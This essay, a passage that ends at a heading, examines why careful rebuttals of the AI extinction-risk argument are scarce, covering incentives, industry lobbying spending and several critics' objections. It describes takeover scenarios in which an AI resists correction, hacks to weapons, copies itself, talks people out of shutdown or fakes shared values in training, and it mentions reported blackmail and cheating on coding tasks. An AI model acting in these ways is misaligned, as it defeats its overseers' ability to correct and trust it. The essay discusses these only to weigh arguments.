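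Because so much is at stake, Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he points out that nobody has a reliable method for controlling even current systems. A careful rebuttal could succeed and still not meet this standard. Suppose a critic shows that premise 4 is poorly supported, and a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction drops from 50% to 5%. That would be a large success for one essay, but 5% was the median estimate in a December 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Bengio considers it far too high to ignore.

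Others who have collected objections complain about insults. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists critics' descriptions of AI safety experts, including "crazy", "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes some accusations, such as a plot by the financial elite to take over the world, as closer to empty attacks on character than to substantial arguments. Both surveys treat doubt as a problem to fix, with the earlier one proposing interventions to reduce it among AI researchers and the later one recommending education. Writers who already consider a belief mistaken may not look hard for the best reasons behind it.

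Sempere had argued that believers in AI risk have searched harder for arguments. Bensinger replied that people might have put more effort into finding arguments *against* AI risk, but that this effort was shallower. Somebody who wants to win an argument at the water cooler or fill a popular science column finds different objections from somebody who works on the question full-time.

He also doubted that unequal effort matters much in such an old debate. Ten times as much work on one side makes a big difference when people are looking for the tenth argument, he wrote, but a much smaller one when they are looking for the thousandth. This would be a good reply if critics had built on one another's work, but a thousand people at water coolers will mostly think of the same ten objections. If nearly all the effort against the argument has been as shallow as Bensinger believes, critics may not yet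 have looked where a good objection would be.

### When silence counts as evidence

A reader of Krueger's post asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics should count as substantial evidence for a position. Another replied that it depends on how many people would have noticed a mistake and bothered to write about it. The lack of a good argument against "2 + 2 = 4" is strong evidence that it is true, because so many people use the sum that someone would surely have found an error. When fewer people know or care about a claim, there may be good arguments against it that nobody has noticed or written up.

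Bayes' theorem makes this precise. The odds that an argument is sound, after we learn that nobody has refuted it, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(no rebuttal | sound) ÷ P(no rebuttal | unsound).

Suppose we start at 50%, and a sound argument would escape any convincing-looking rebuttal 95% of the time. The result then depends on how often an *unsound* argument would escape too:

| Chance that an unsound argument would go unrefuted | Probability that the argument is sound |
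|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |

If experts have little motive to write rebuttals and earn little credit for them, the AI risk argument belongs near the bottom of the table, and silence is almost no evidence that critics lack an answer. A few careful rebuttals do exist, but the figures are based on the assumption that there are none, so the evidence is even weaker.

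Anyone who treats the silence as strong evidence therefore has to show that an unsound argument would have met a careful rebuttal by now. The people or organisations most likely to have made sure of one are those with a lot of money to lose.

### Companies with billions at stake

Mancur Olson thought that some groups do supply themselves with public goods. In what he called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay for all of it, even if everyone else contributed nothing. For example, a shipping company that often loses vessels on a reef may build a lighthouse there, even though its rivals will use it too.

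AI companies look like a privileged group, meaning that at least one member would gain enough from a rebuttal to pay for it alone. Suppose a strict law inspired by the AI risk argument would cost one company $10 billion. A rebuttal that takes 300 hours at $200 an hour costs $60,000, so the company would profit from commissioning it if it reduced the chance of the law by more than six in a million. Neither free-riding nor a lack of motivation should stop such a company. One might therefore think that if a good answer existed, a company would already have paid someone to write it.

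One LessWrong member wrote that people who work on AI safety have an incentive to say that it is important, while hardly anyone has much incentive to say the opposite. Another member was astonished by this and replied that researchers who enjoy building more powerful systems, and get rich from it, would rather not consider that they may be doing harm, and that their incentives "easily seem 10x stronger". This member added that tobacco, energy and meat companies all play down the dangers of their products, and that technology companies already had lobbyists producing large volumes of arguments against worrying about AI.

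The first member answered that people who do not want to think about a hypothesis are unlikely to spend long working out why it is false. If a government seriously considered regulating AI, the industry would probably lobby, but for public relations "just ignoring critics often seems to be a good strategy". None of the lobbyists' arguments seemed to have reached LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people decide whether to devote their money and careers to AI safety.

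They disagreed about what a company buys when an argument threatens its profits. Since 2025, AI companies and their investors have spent enough in public for us to check.

### What the industry paid for

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This made it hard for their companies to commission rebuttals that called the warning groundless.

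The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is not alive and so has no wish to kill anybody. This disputes a premise of the risk argument, but it does not answer the usual reply, that a system with a goal can resist people without hating them. Andreessen could have afforded to hire philosophers to address that reply, so a lack of money does not explain why he left it unanswered.

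Other critics attacked motives. During the week of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, published an essay that described AI safety as a rallying cry for what looked like attempted regulatory capture. The theory is that large AI companies ask for rules because rules make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Like other attacks on motives, this does not address any of the five premises.

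The large sums arrived in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, were backing a $100 million political network called Leading the Future. It would use campaign donations and digital advertisements to help politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as hindering the industry. The network is centred on a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums to influence American elections. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, describes the network's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. A politician can support such a framework without having any opinion about superintelligence.

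Reports differ on the totals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million in donations, while Citation Needed reports $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent on 50 races. The largest single expense was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. That amount would have paid for more than 130 careful rebuttals at $60,000 each.

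Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI, so most voters who saw them would not have learned that it was at issue. Leading the Future's money paid for one that told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

A second network, Public First, wants tighter regulation and used the same methods. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is one of the largest AI companies. Anthropic also gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the gift was made on condition that the money did not go to elections. So AI companies do not all have an interest in seeing the argument refuted.

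By the autumn, public anger about AI was mostly about other things. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races and that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Cryptocurrency companies, which pioneered this kind of campaign, did no better. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the two industries together spent $250 million, and most of their spending on competitive races backed losers.

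Refuting a premise of an AI risk argument will not change the mind of a voter who dislikes the data centre at the edge of town, so the industry's publicity was about data centres. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) describes the work of Build American AI, a nonprofit in the Leading the Future network that said it had $50 million in reserve. In one post, the nonprofit wrote, "Data centers are not evil," then mentioned jobs.

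### titotal's prediction

Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) forecast that technology executives would use research by academics with corporate links. In 2024, titotal suggested that strict regulation might lead AI companies to fund debunkers.

Money did arrive, but little of it seems to have gone to debunkers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* uncovered the closest example of such funding in November 2026. More than 80 influencers on X had posted links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". The links passed through a tracking address that the investigator, Philip Dowdell, connects with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks. He found at least two dozen such campaigns about AI, and signs that somebody had also paid for several of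 the articles.

Dowdell infers most of the payments from the links, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic also has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies. But one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. According to Model Republic, the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about selling chips to China, so even here refuting the AI risk argument was not the main purpose.

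titotal was therefore right that fear of regulation would loosen the industry's purse strings, but nobody has shown that a company paid for a careful rebuttal. One could have done so secretly, since nonprofits like Build American AI need not name their donors. A secret payment would still have to produce a public text, however, and few such texts exist. The best-known recent one, by Barnett and colleagues, does come from people with a commercial interest, because its authors founded the AI company Mechanize.

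The AI industry had the money and the motive to fund rebuttals, but it paid for slogans. This is weaker evidence that critics have no answer than it first appears, because a company can fund rebuttals without having a good answer. From the 1950s, tobacco companies funded scientists and publicity to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and oil companies later did the same with climate change. Both found people to attack claims that were true. If AI companies had wanted rebuttals, we would expect many scholarly-looking ones by now, sound or unsound. The lack of such a literature suggests that the companies were not trying to buy rebuttals at all.

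They had good reasons not to. A campaign against regulation needs only doubt, and it doesn't have to pay for that because experts already disagree about AI risk. A long reply would also draw attention to the argument, as Greenblatt pointed out. A Fox News interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the worry that AI would tell people they were no longer in charge. He answered in one sentence that things did not seem to him to be heading that way, which did not commit him to claiming any particular flaw in the argument.

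The member who thought ignoring critics was often the better strategy therefore came closer to predicting what the industry did, though the other member was right that it would spend heavily. The spending matters much less to the Bayes' theorem calculation than one would expect, because companies that preferred to buy advertisements could easily have left an unsound argument unrefuted.

### Sound, vague or not yet worked out

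People who say that critics have "no answer" may mean any of three things, only one of which counts in the argument's favor.

People who say critics have no answer may mean that the argument is sound, so nobody could write a correct rebuttal. A capable critic who spent months on it would then either be persuaded, as Karnofsky was, or publish something with a mistake in it. Readers who accept the argument will tend to explain every failed rebuttal this way, but a rebuttal can also fail because the critic attacked the wrong premise.

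The argument may instead be too vague to refute. A reader told Bensinger that the statement "general intelligence is very powerful" seemed crucial to his case, and asked what it meant. Bensinger answered that general intelligence is whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected them for it. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, a program that reasons brilliantly, but only about Go positions. His answer is clearer, but it leaves open how much power such an ability brings, and what observation would show that it brings less than he thinks.

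When another reader pointed to an unstated assumption in his reasoning, Bensinger replied that people could go on listing assumptions indefinitely. He has a point, since no argument states everything it relies on. But this also means that when a critic refutes a step, a defender can always add another assumption to repair it. Carlini had the same trouble with InstaHide because its "privacy" was undefined.

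A critic can carefully rebut a vague argument by identifying the vagueness as its fault. In premise 1, for example, "goal" need only mean that a system works steadily at the tasks people give it, but premise 4 needs a goal that the system will defend against its own makers. A critic could argue that the first kind of goal does not imply the second, and then answer the reply that training for long and difficult tasks tends to produce both. She probably could not prove that the risk is tiny. If the case for the risk depends on loose analogies and ambiguous concepts, so does any confident case against it. She could honestly conclude only that nobody has established the argument, which would not reassure readers with Bengio's standard of evidence.

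Finally, critics may have a good reason to reject the argument that they have not worked out. This could apply to some AI researchers mentioned in the LessWrong exchange, who apparently entered the field because writings on AI safety convinced them that human-level AI was possible and important, but not that it would be very hard to control. They now build AI systems, and may have learned things about how trained systems behave that they have never tried to write down. They may also be fooling themselves. As Bengio says, developers who face great uncertainty can easily persuade themselves that they will find a sufficient solution in time.

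Bengio himself gives some weight to reasons that people cannot spell out. He defends the survey's 5% estimate by arguing that experts absorb an understanding of the world and apply it through intuition, which can be very valuable. The researchers who gave estimates below 5% were using intuition too. He would say that low estimates need better support because a mistake in that direction could kill everyone, which is a reasonable rule for policy. But that is no reason to think the optimists' intuitions are less accurate than the pessimists'. A researcher with an optimistic intuition may need months of work to turn it into a careful rebuttal, and nobody has asked her to do that work.

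## The view that careful rebuttals have already been written

Careful rebuttals may already exist, spread over journals, blogs and podcasts, and the people who complain that they are scarce may have missed them. If so, the explanations so far rest on a false assumption, and we should ask instead why so few readers know what experts have written.

This objection applies to at least one of the complaints. Swoboda and colleagues wrote in their preprint that hardly any scholarly publications develop the case against AI risk, and gave one example of an exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Their bibliography lists a blog post by Thorstad but not the paper against the intelligence explosion that he had published in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024. If seven scholars writing about this gap overlooked a paper in a leading journal, other people have probably overlooked more.

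Still, a handful of papers and posts may not together answer the whole argument, which has five premises: (1) people will build goal-directed systems far more capable than themselves; (2) the systems' goals will differ from what their makers intended; (3) almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources; (4) such a system will therefore resist correction; and (5) it will win.

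### Three popular arguments

Swoboda and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing rigour. They rewrote each of the three most common objections as premises and a conclusion, then tested them. They judged that none gives a compelling reason to pay less attention to the risk.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate the debate, and turning companies and politicians towards the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it does. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction were distracting politicians. Swoboda and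 colleagues allow that there may be some distraction.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only when combined with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so we can work on those and need not study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues imagine scientists who each act reasonably, but whose separate discoveries are dangerous together. If this does not count as frailty, the argument's first premise is false. If it does, then every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to do. Dealing with the relevant frailties might also require studying superintelligence.

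Only the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument challenges any premises of the AI risk argument, namely premises 4 and 5. Before a machine could destroy us, people would have to build it, give it resources and weapons, and fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that once a superintelligence exists, it could hack its way to weapons, copy itself and talk people out of shutting it down. They think people have a better chance of preventing this earlier, when deciding whether to build it at all. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

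These verdicts depend partly on how superintelligence is defined. Swoboda and colleagues define it as far better than people at virtually everything, including persuasion, so unsurprisingly people cannot outwit it. They also divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, expect a long period in between when systems can resist control only sometimes, and they would put the most useful checkpoints there. The journal version of Swoboda and colleagues' paper appeared online on 25 November 2025, the same day Barnett and colleagues published their objection.

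More importantly, a test of the most popular arguments tells us little about the most careful ones.

### Garfinkel and Grace

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. That July he went through the case for AI risk in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a 158-minute podcast from 80,000 Hours, the organisation whose article alarms the imaginary Emily. Garfinkel wanted to present the other side fairly before raising objections, so he and his interviewer spent most of the first hour explaining why AI might matter so much.

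One of Garfinkel's objections is to premise 2. Defenders say that human preferences are too subtle for anyone to write down, so a machine will end up with the wrong ones. Garfinkel answers that engineers already train systems to do things nobody can write down, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters, and that they might train systems to follow human preferences in the same way.

He also attacks a common argument for premise 3, that the systems we build will probably seize resources because most possible goals would lead a system to do so. He objects that to predict a design, we need to know how people will arrive at it, and counting the possible designs does not tell us that. The windows of an aeroplane with 100 windows can be open or closed in 2^100 arrangements, and manufacturers choose the only one in which they are all closed. A defender could reply that engineers can see whether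 a window is closed but cannot see what goal a system has acquired.

Garfinkel's third target is the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system jumps far ahead of everything else. If abilities grow gradually instead, people should see small failures before large ones. He still took the danger seriously and wanted AI safety to expand, but he was uncomfortable that so much money and so many careers depended on arguments that few people had checked. He found some newer arguments more plausible, but they existed mainly as a few blog posts.

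Soren replied to Garfinkel at length, in 80 minutes of video recorded for an AI safety reading group. He mainly complained that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about sudden takeoff. He added that an interview is a poor format for this work, since speakers choose their words loosely and do not cite passages. Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel, answered that he would probably not have time to watch the video, and pointed to four documents in which Garfinkel had written out parts of his case. Soren had seen these early on and dismissed them, but now promised to read them properly.

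Hearing both sides would therefore take four hours, plus time to read the documents, one of which is a set of slides. Lempel remembered that Garfinkel had been writing up more of his argument but did not know whether he still was. Garfinkel's criticism does most of what a careful rebuttal should, but it is not collected in one place.

Grace's 2022 essay is the most systematic of the candidate rebuttals. She works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For each gap she finds in the argument for AI risk, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters.

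Her main objection to premise 1 is that "goal-directed" has several meanings. In the strict sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever best serves its goal, so it would try to control everything useful. But a company could build a house-tidying robot out of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do it. Businesses might prefer such machines for the same reason they prefer employees who follow rules.

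Defenders reply that a system with inconsistent preferences will notice that they leave it worse off and will make itself more consistent. Grace gives an example in which this fails. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is unstable, and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones.

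Grace disputes premise 2, arguing that a machine's values need only be close enough to ours. People differ in their values too, and nobody calls it a catastrophe when someone else's prevail. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this omission to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but a system that has learned from many photographs almost never does. She makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to share our values, because its real goals could be anything.

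However, Grace does not claim to have refuted the argument. She calls her points gaps, thinks some of them can probably be filled, and says she has not reviewed the literature. She mostly leaves the defenders' replies for later.

### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) focuses on the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He first shows how much growth this takes. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, but passes a thousand times its starting level just before becoming infinite at month 18. A quantity that doubles every two years needs 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Rapid growth also tends to slow down. World population growth, for example, slowed after a well-known 1960 model projected that the population would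 become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- Growth usually runs into bottlenecks.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

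Thorstad then returns to Bostrom, arguing that the research needed to keep hardware capacity doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had inferred from the history of computing that capacity could keep doubling without any increase in the effort spent on improving machines.

If he is right, a single system is less likely to get far ahead of all its rivals, which weakens premise 5. He acknowledges that recent arguments for AI risk don't rely on an intelligence explosion. People who make these arguments have to show in some other way how AI could defeat humanity, and he thinks they have not yet done so in enough detail.

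In an interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025), Thorstad explained why he had chosen to rebut the intelligence explosion. People kept asking him to respond to forum posts and chat messages, but he wanted something that met academic standards. Around 2021 only the intelligence explosion qualified, because the philosophers David Chalmers and Bostrom had both defended it in print, though he thought it was already losing popularity. So he refuted the version of the AI risk argument that was easiest to answer in a journal, while many defenders were moving on to others.

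Thorstad hears two kinds of reply. Some people agree that the explosion is doubtful but say they worry about AI for other reasons. Others say they only meant that AI would improve until it matched or somewhat exceeded people. Thorstad regards this "weak" version as a retreat, because a 2012 anthology on the subject included accelerating growth in its definition.

The fullest published defence, *Rebooting the singularity*, takes the second approach. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, whom Thorstad thanks for comments on a draft of his paper, wrote it with a colleague who posts as cdkg. They argue that the weak version is almost as worrying as the strong one and much easier to support, and they add a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum checked their figures against the source and found mistakes, including a lower bound of 0.082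 that should have been 0.82. cdkg agreed that two errors needed correcting.

The two also disagreed about the model's assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful AI researchers. cdkg compared this to copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would be as good as she is, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker people. The commenter replied that a firm staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Neither persuaded the other, and whether growth accelerates depends partly on who is right.

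Some defenders have conceded some points. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of an academic talk, reports sustained criticism from philosophers and accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI dangerously fast. Careful rebuttals therefore do exist for this one part of the argument, and defenders have answered them in detail.

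### "AI as Normal Technology" and AI 2027

The most widely read alternative to the AI risk argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They deny that a more capable system is automatically a more powerful one. AI affects the world only when people deploy it, which requires companies to turn models into products, users to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws to adapt. A system cannot remove these obstacles by improving its own design. They add in a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that keeping AI under control without giving it our values does not look especially hard. They therefore reject premises 1 and 5, and think that people can handle the resistance in premise 4.

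The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. AI Futures Project also wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at cautious institutions. Hospitals may take decades to adopt an official tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars needed two decades of careful testing. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months, so more efficient learners could avoid such a delay. Above all, it argues that AI laboratories face little regulation and are good at using AI, so the obstacles are smallest where AI is improving AI.

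AI Futures Project also mocks the idea that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. It recommends a tongue-in-cheek paper by Ben Garfinkel and coauthors that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human.

Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's reply point by point, because they thought he had mostly talked past them and that they would only talk past him in turn. For example, they had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have perfected human forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they consider biological limits irrelevant. They prefer moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them in a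 year.

In a note in the original essay, they warn that they are stating a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument, which would have made the essay several times longer. By their own account, then, it is not yet a careful rebuttal in the sense used here. They planned to finish a book in late 2026, for publication in 2027. Defenders of the AI risk arguments have already replied to the essay. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) says the counterarguments could fill a book too, and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

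In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the models behind AI 2027's dates. One of them included a scenario in which the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on adds up to 60. The curve therefore reaches any level of ability within five years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The forecasters replied at length, admitted some errors and revised their work, but still thought such rapid progress was plausible. The critique is careful, but it addresses a forecast, which could be wrong by decades even if all five premises of the AI risk argument are true.

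### Two answers to one book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave critics a single text to aim at, and two of the fullest replies take very different approaches.

Barnett and colleagues dispute the book's evidence for premise 2 as well as the "one try" premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children but produced creatures who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI system directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

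Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of AI behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitism, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues object that these are all human vices. They complain that defenders don't count friendly behaviour as evidence of friendliness, because a hostile system would fake it. They write that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might in theory be planning to poison the office, but we would want a specific reason to suspect it.

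A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so it does not matter whether an AI's drives are alien. Another argued that today's systems are too weak to carry out a long deception, so we should not expect to catch them deceiving us. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated this second reply, and say that a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems cannot be tested. The disagreement is about whether a chain of reasoning can justify alarm before any observation supports it. The person who posted the copy replied to some of the comments, but had not written the essay or read the book.

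The second reply came from a philosophy blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog. He agrees that the situation is dire but thinks near-certainty of doom is unjustified. He lists five ways in which humanity could escape, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies what remains:

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that disaster is still ahead |
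|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such systems | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The result is sensitive to the middle rows. If we put 50% in each of them, the final figure is 9%.

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is hard, so better methods are also less likely to succeed, and he thinks Bentham's Bulldog has not lowered their chance of success enough. Disaster could also come by other routes, as Soares objected to Carlsmith's calculation. And people who are unsure tend to choose moderate probabilities, which multiply to a small number if there are enough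 stages. Multiplying probabilities over many stages can also make the risk look high. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, it has a 63% chance of dying out within the century.

Bentham's Bulldog had already replied that he was taking the earlier failures into account, and that people also err by forgetting to multiply. Harms talked to him before publishing and checked that he had understood each stage. Bentham's Bulldog corrected some mistakes in his review. Harms added a note to his essay after a reader pointed out that he might have taken a remark about training too literally, in which case much of one section would fail. This exchange comes closest of them all to two people working through an argument together, but the critic, Bentham's Bulldog, urges his readers to take jobs in AI alignment.

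### Who the critics are

| Critic | Source of income | Step disputed | Opinion of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | An institute that studied threats to humanity | 2, 3 and sudden jumps | Wants more work on AI safety |
| Grace | A research group that studies AI risk | Mainly 1 and 2 | Thinks some gaps can be filled |
| Thorstad | University posts and grants, some from effective altruist donors | The intelligence explosion | Thinks the risk much lower than believers do |
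| Narayanan and Kapoor | A university | 1, 4 and 5 | Would treat AI like other powerful technology |
| titotal | Had earned nothing from such articles by 2024 | The date of 1 | Sceptical |
| Barnett and colleagues | An AI company they founded | 2 and the "one try" premise | Reject the case for near-certain extinction |
| Bentham's Bulldog | A blog | Confidence in the whole chain | Wants much more done |

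Five of these seven wrote from within the effective altruism movement or close to it, as we would expect if there is a motivation gap. The exceptions also had unusual motives. Barnett and his co-founders say critics accuse their company of bringing about the end of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor already wrote about AI for a living and wanted to offer an alternative to a worldview they thought dominated the debate.

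Thorstad told Haimes that he first worked on these subjects because they were part of a job funded mostly by effective altruists, and that he now has a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on Silicon Valley money. A sceptic may suspect that critics with such funding go easy on their funders, though Thorstad has not obviously done so, since he wants them to spend less on existential risk. Organisations that worry about AI will also mostly hire people who share the worry, which may help explain why several careful critics still think the danger is serious. Their continued concern is therefore only weak evidence that critics have no answer.

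Thorstad's account is also consistent with free-riding, where an expert writes a rebuttal only if nobody else has done the job properly. He had read earlier responses to the intelligence explosion, disliked most of them, and wrote a careful one of his own because he thought a better one was needed.

Academic credit seems to have played little part, since only Thorstad's contribution was a conventional journal article. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They were already well known, so a younger critic could not count on the same reward.

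The claim that the rebuttals already exist is therefore about half right. Readers can find careful criticism of every premise, but they have to assemble it from seven places, and the critics disagree with one another. Garfinkel and Bentham's Bulldog want more money to go to AI safety, and Thorstad wants less. No single text goes through the whole argument, rejects it and answers the main replies.

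### How defenders respond

In 2024 titotal compared the reception of two critics and concluded that a critic who wants attention would do better to be rude. The philosopher Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism in a magazine article that titotal found hostile and muddled. The article drew a lot of discussion, several follow-up posts and a direct answer from Scott Alexander. At the same time, Thorstad was presenting his peer-reviewed case against the intelligence explosion, which received modest upvotes and a few comments.

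The comparison is not quite fair, because Wenar attacked people and a whole movement, while Thorstad attacked a claim about growth rates. The neglect also didn't last. Harris (2024) summarized the paper for the forum that May in *Summary*, which scored 47, about the same as the later announcement of *Rebooting the singularity*. A comment below the summary links to expert evaluations of the paper. Still, the attention came late, and some of it was shallow. One commenter who had read only the summary accused Thorstad of confusing two versions of the hypothesis.

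Prominent defenders can also be dismissive. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an interview in which Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had to tell these latecomers to get off his lawn. Newport, who is one of those critics, took this to mean that only early believers may join the discussion. The remark may have been a joke, but it would not encourage anyone to spend months on a rebuttal.

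Critics who engage with AI risk arguments often hear that they have answered the wrong argument. Soren told Garfinkel that some of his targets were not in the original texts. Defenders of the weak singularity told Thorstad that they had never claimed more. Harms says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a short introduction, and that its authors' pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. If so, a critic who refutes every page has still not addressed the main reason for their confidence. Each reply may be correct, but together they support Barnett and colleagues' complaint that there is no standard text to answer.

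A philosophy journal published *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) as a target article and set aside a section for responses. Cappelen and colleagues classify the ways humanity might survive, such as AI never becoming extremely powerful or people reliably detecting and disabling dangerous systems. They argue that each story faces its own challenges, and they use the classification to roughly estimate the probability of doom. By Christmas Day the journal had published one response. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

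## What happened when people were paid to criticise the argument

Most of the critics described so far were not paid specifically for their rebuttals. If the work and the poor reward keep other critics quiet, paying them should lead more of them to write. A fee gives an expert a reason to write even if she is waiting for a colleague to do it, does not care what people believe about AI, or would otherwise work on a publication for her CV. But if critics have no answer to the argument, a fee should produce only rebuttals that fail when somebody checks them. Several funders, nearly all of them worried about AI themselves, have offered money since 2022.

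A good paid rebuttal would be strong evidence that critics have an answer, but a lack of paid rebuttals would be much weaker evidence that they don't, because the money might have been too little or the judges impossible to persuade. For example, if a rebuttal takes 300 hours and a researcher would work only 20 of them unpaid, then at $200 an hour the researcher would need a fee of $56,000.

### The Future Fund's prize

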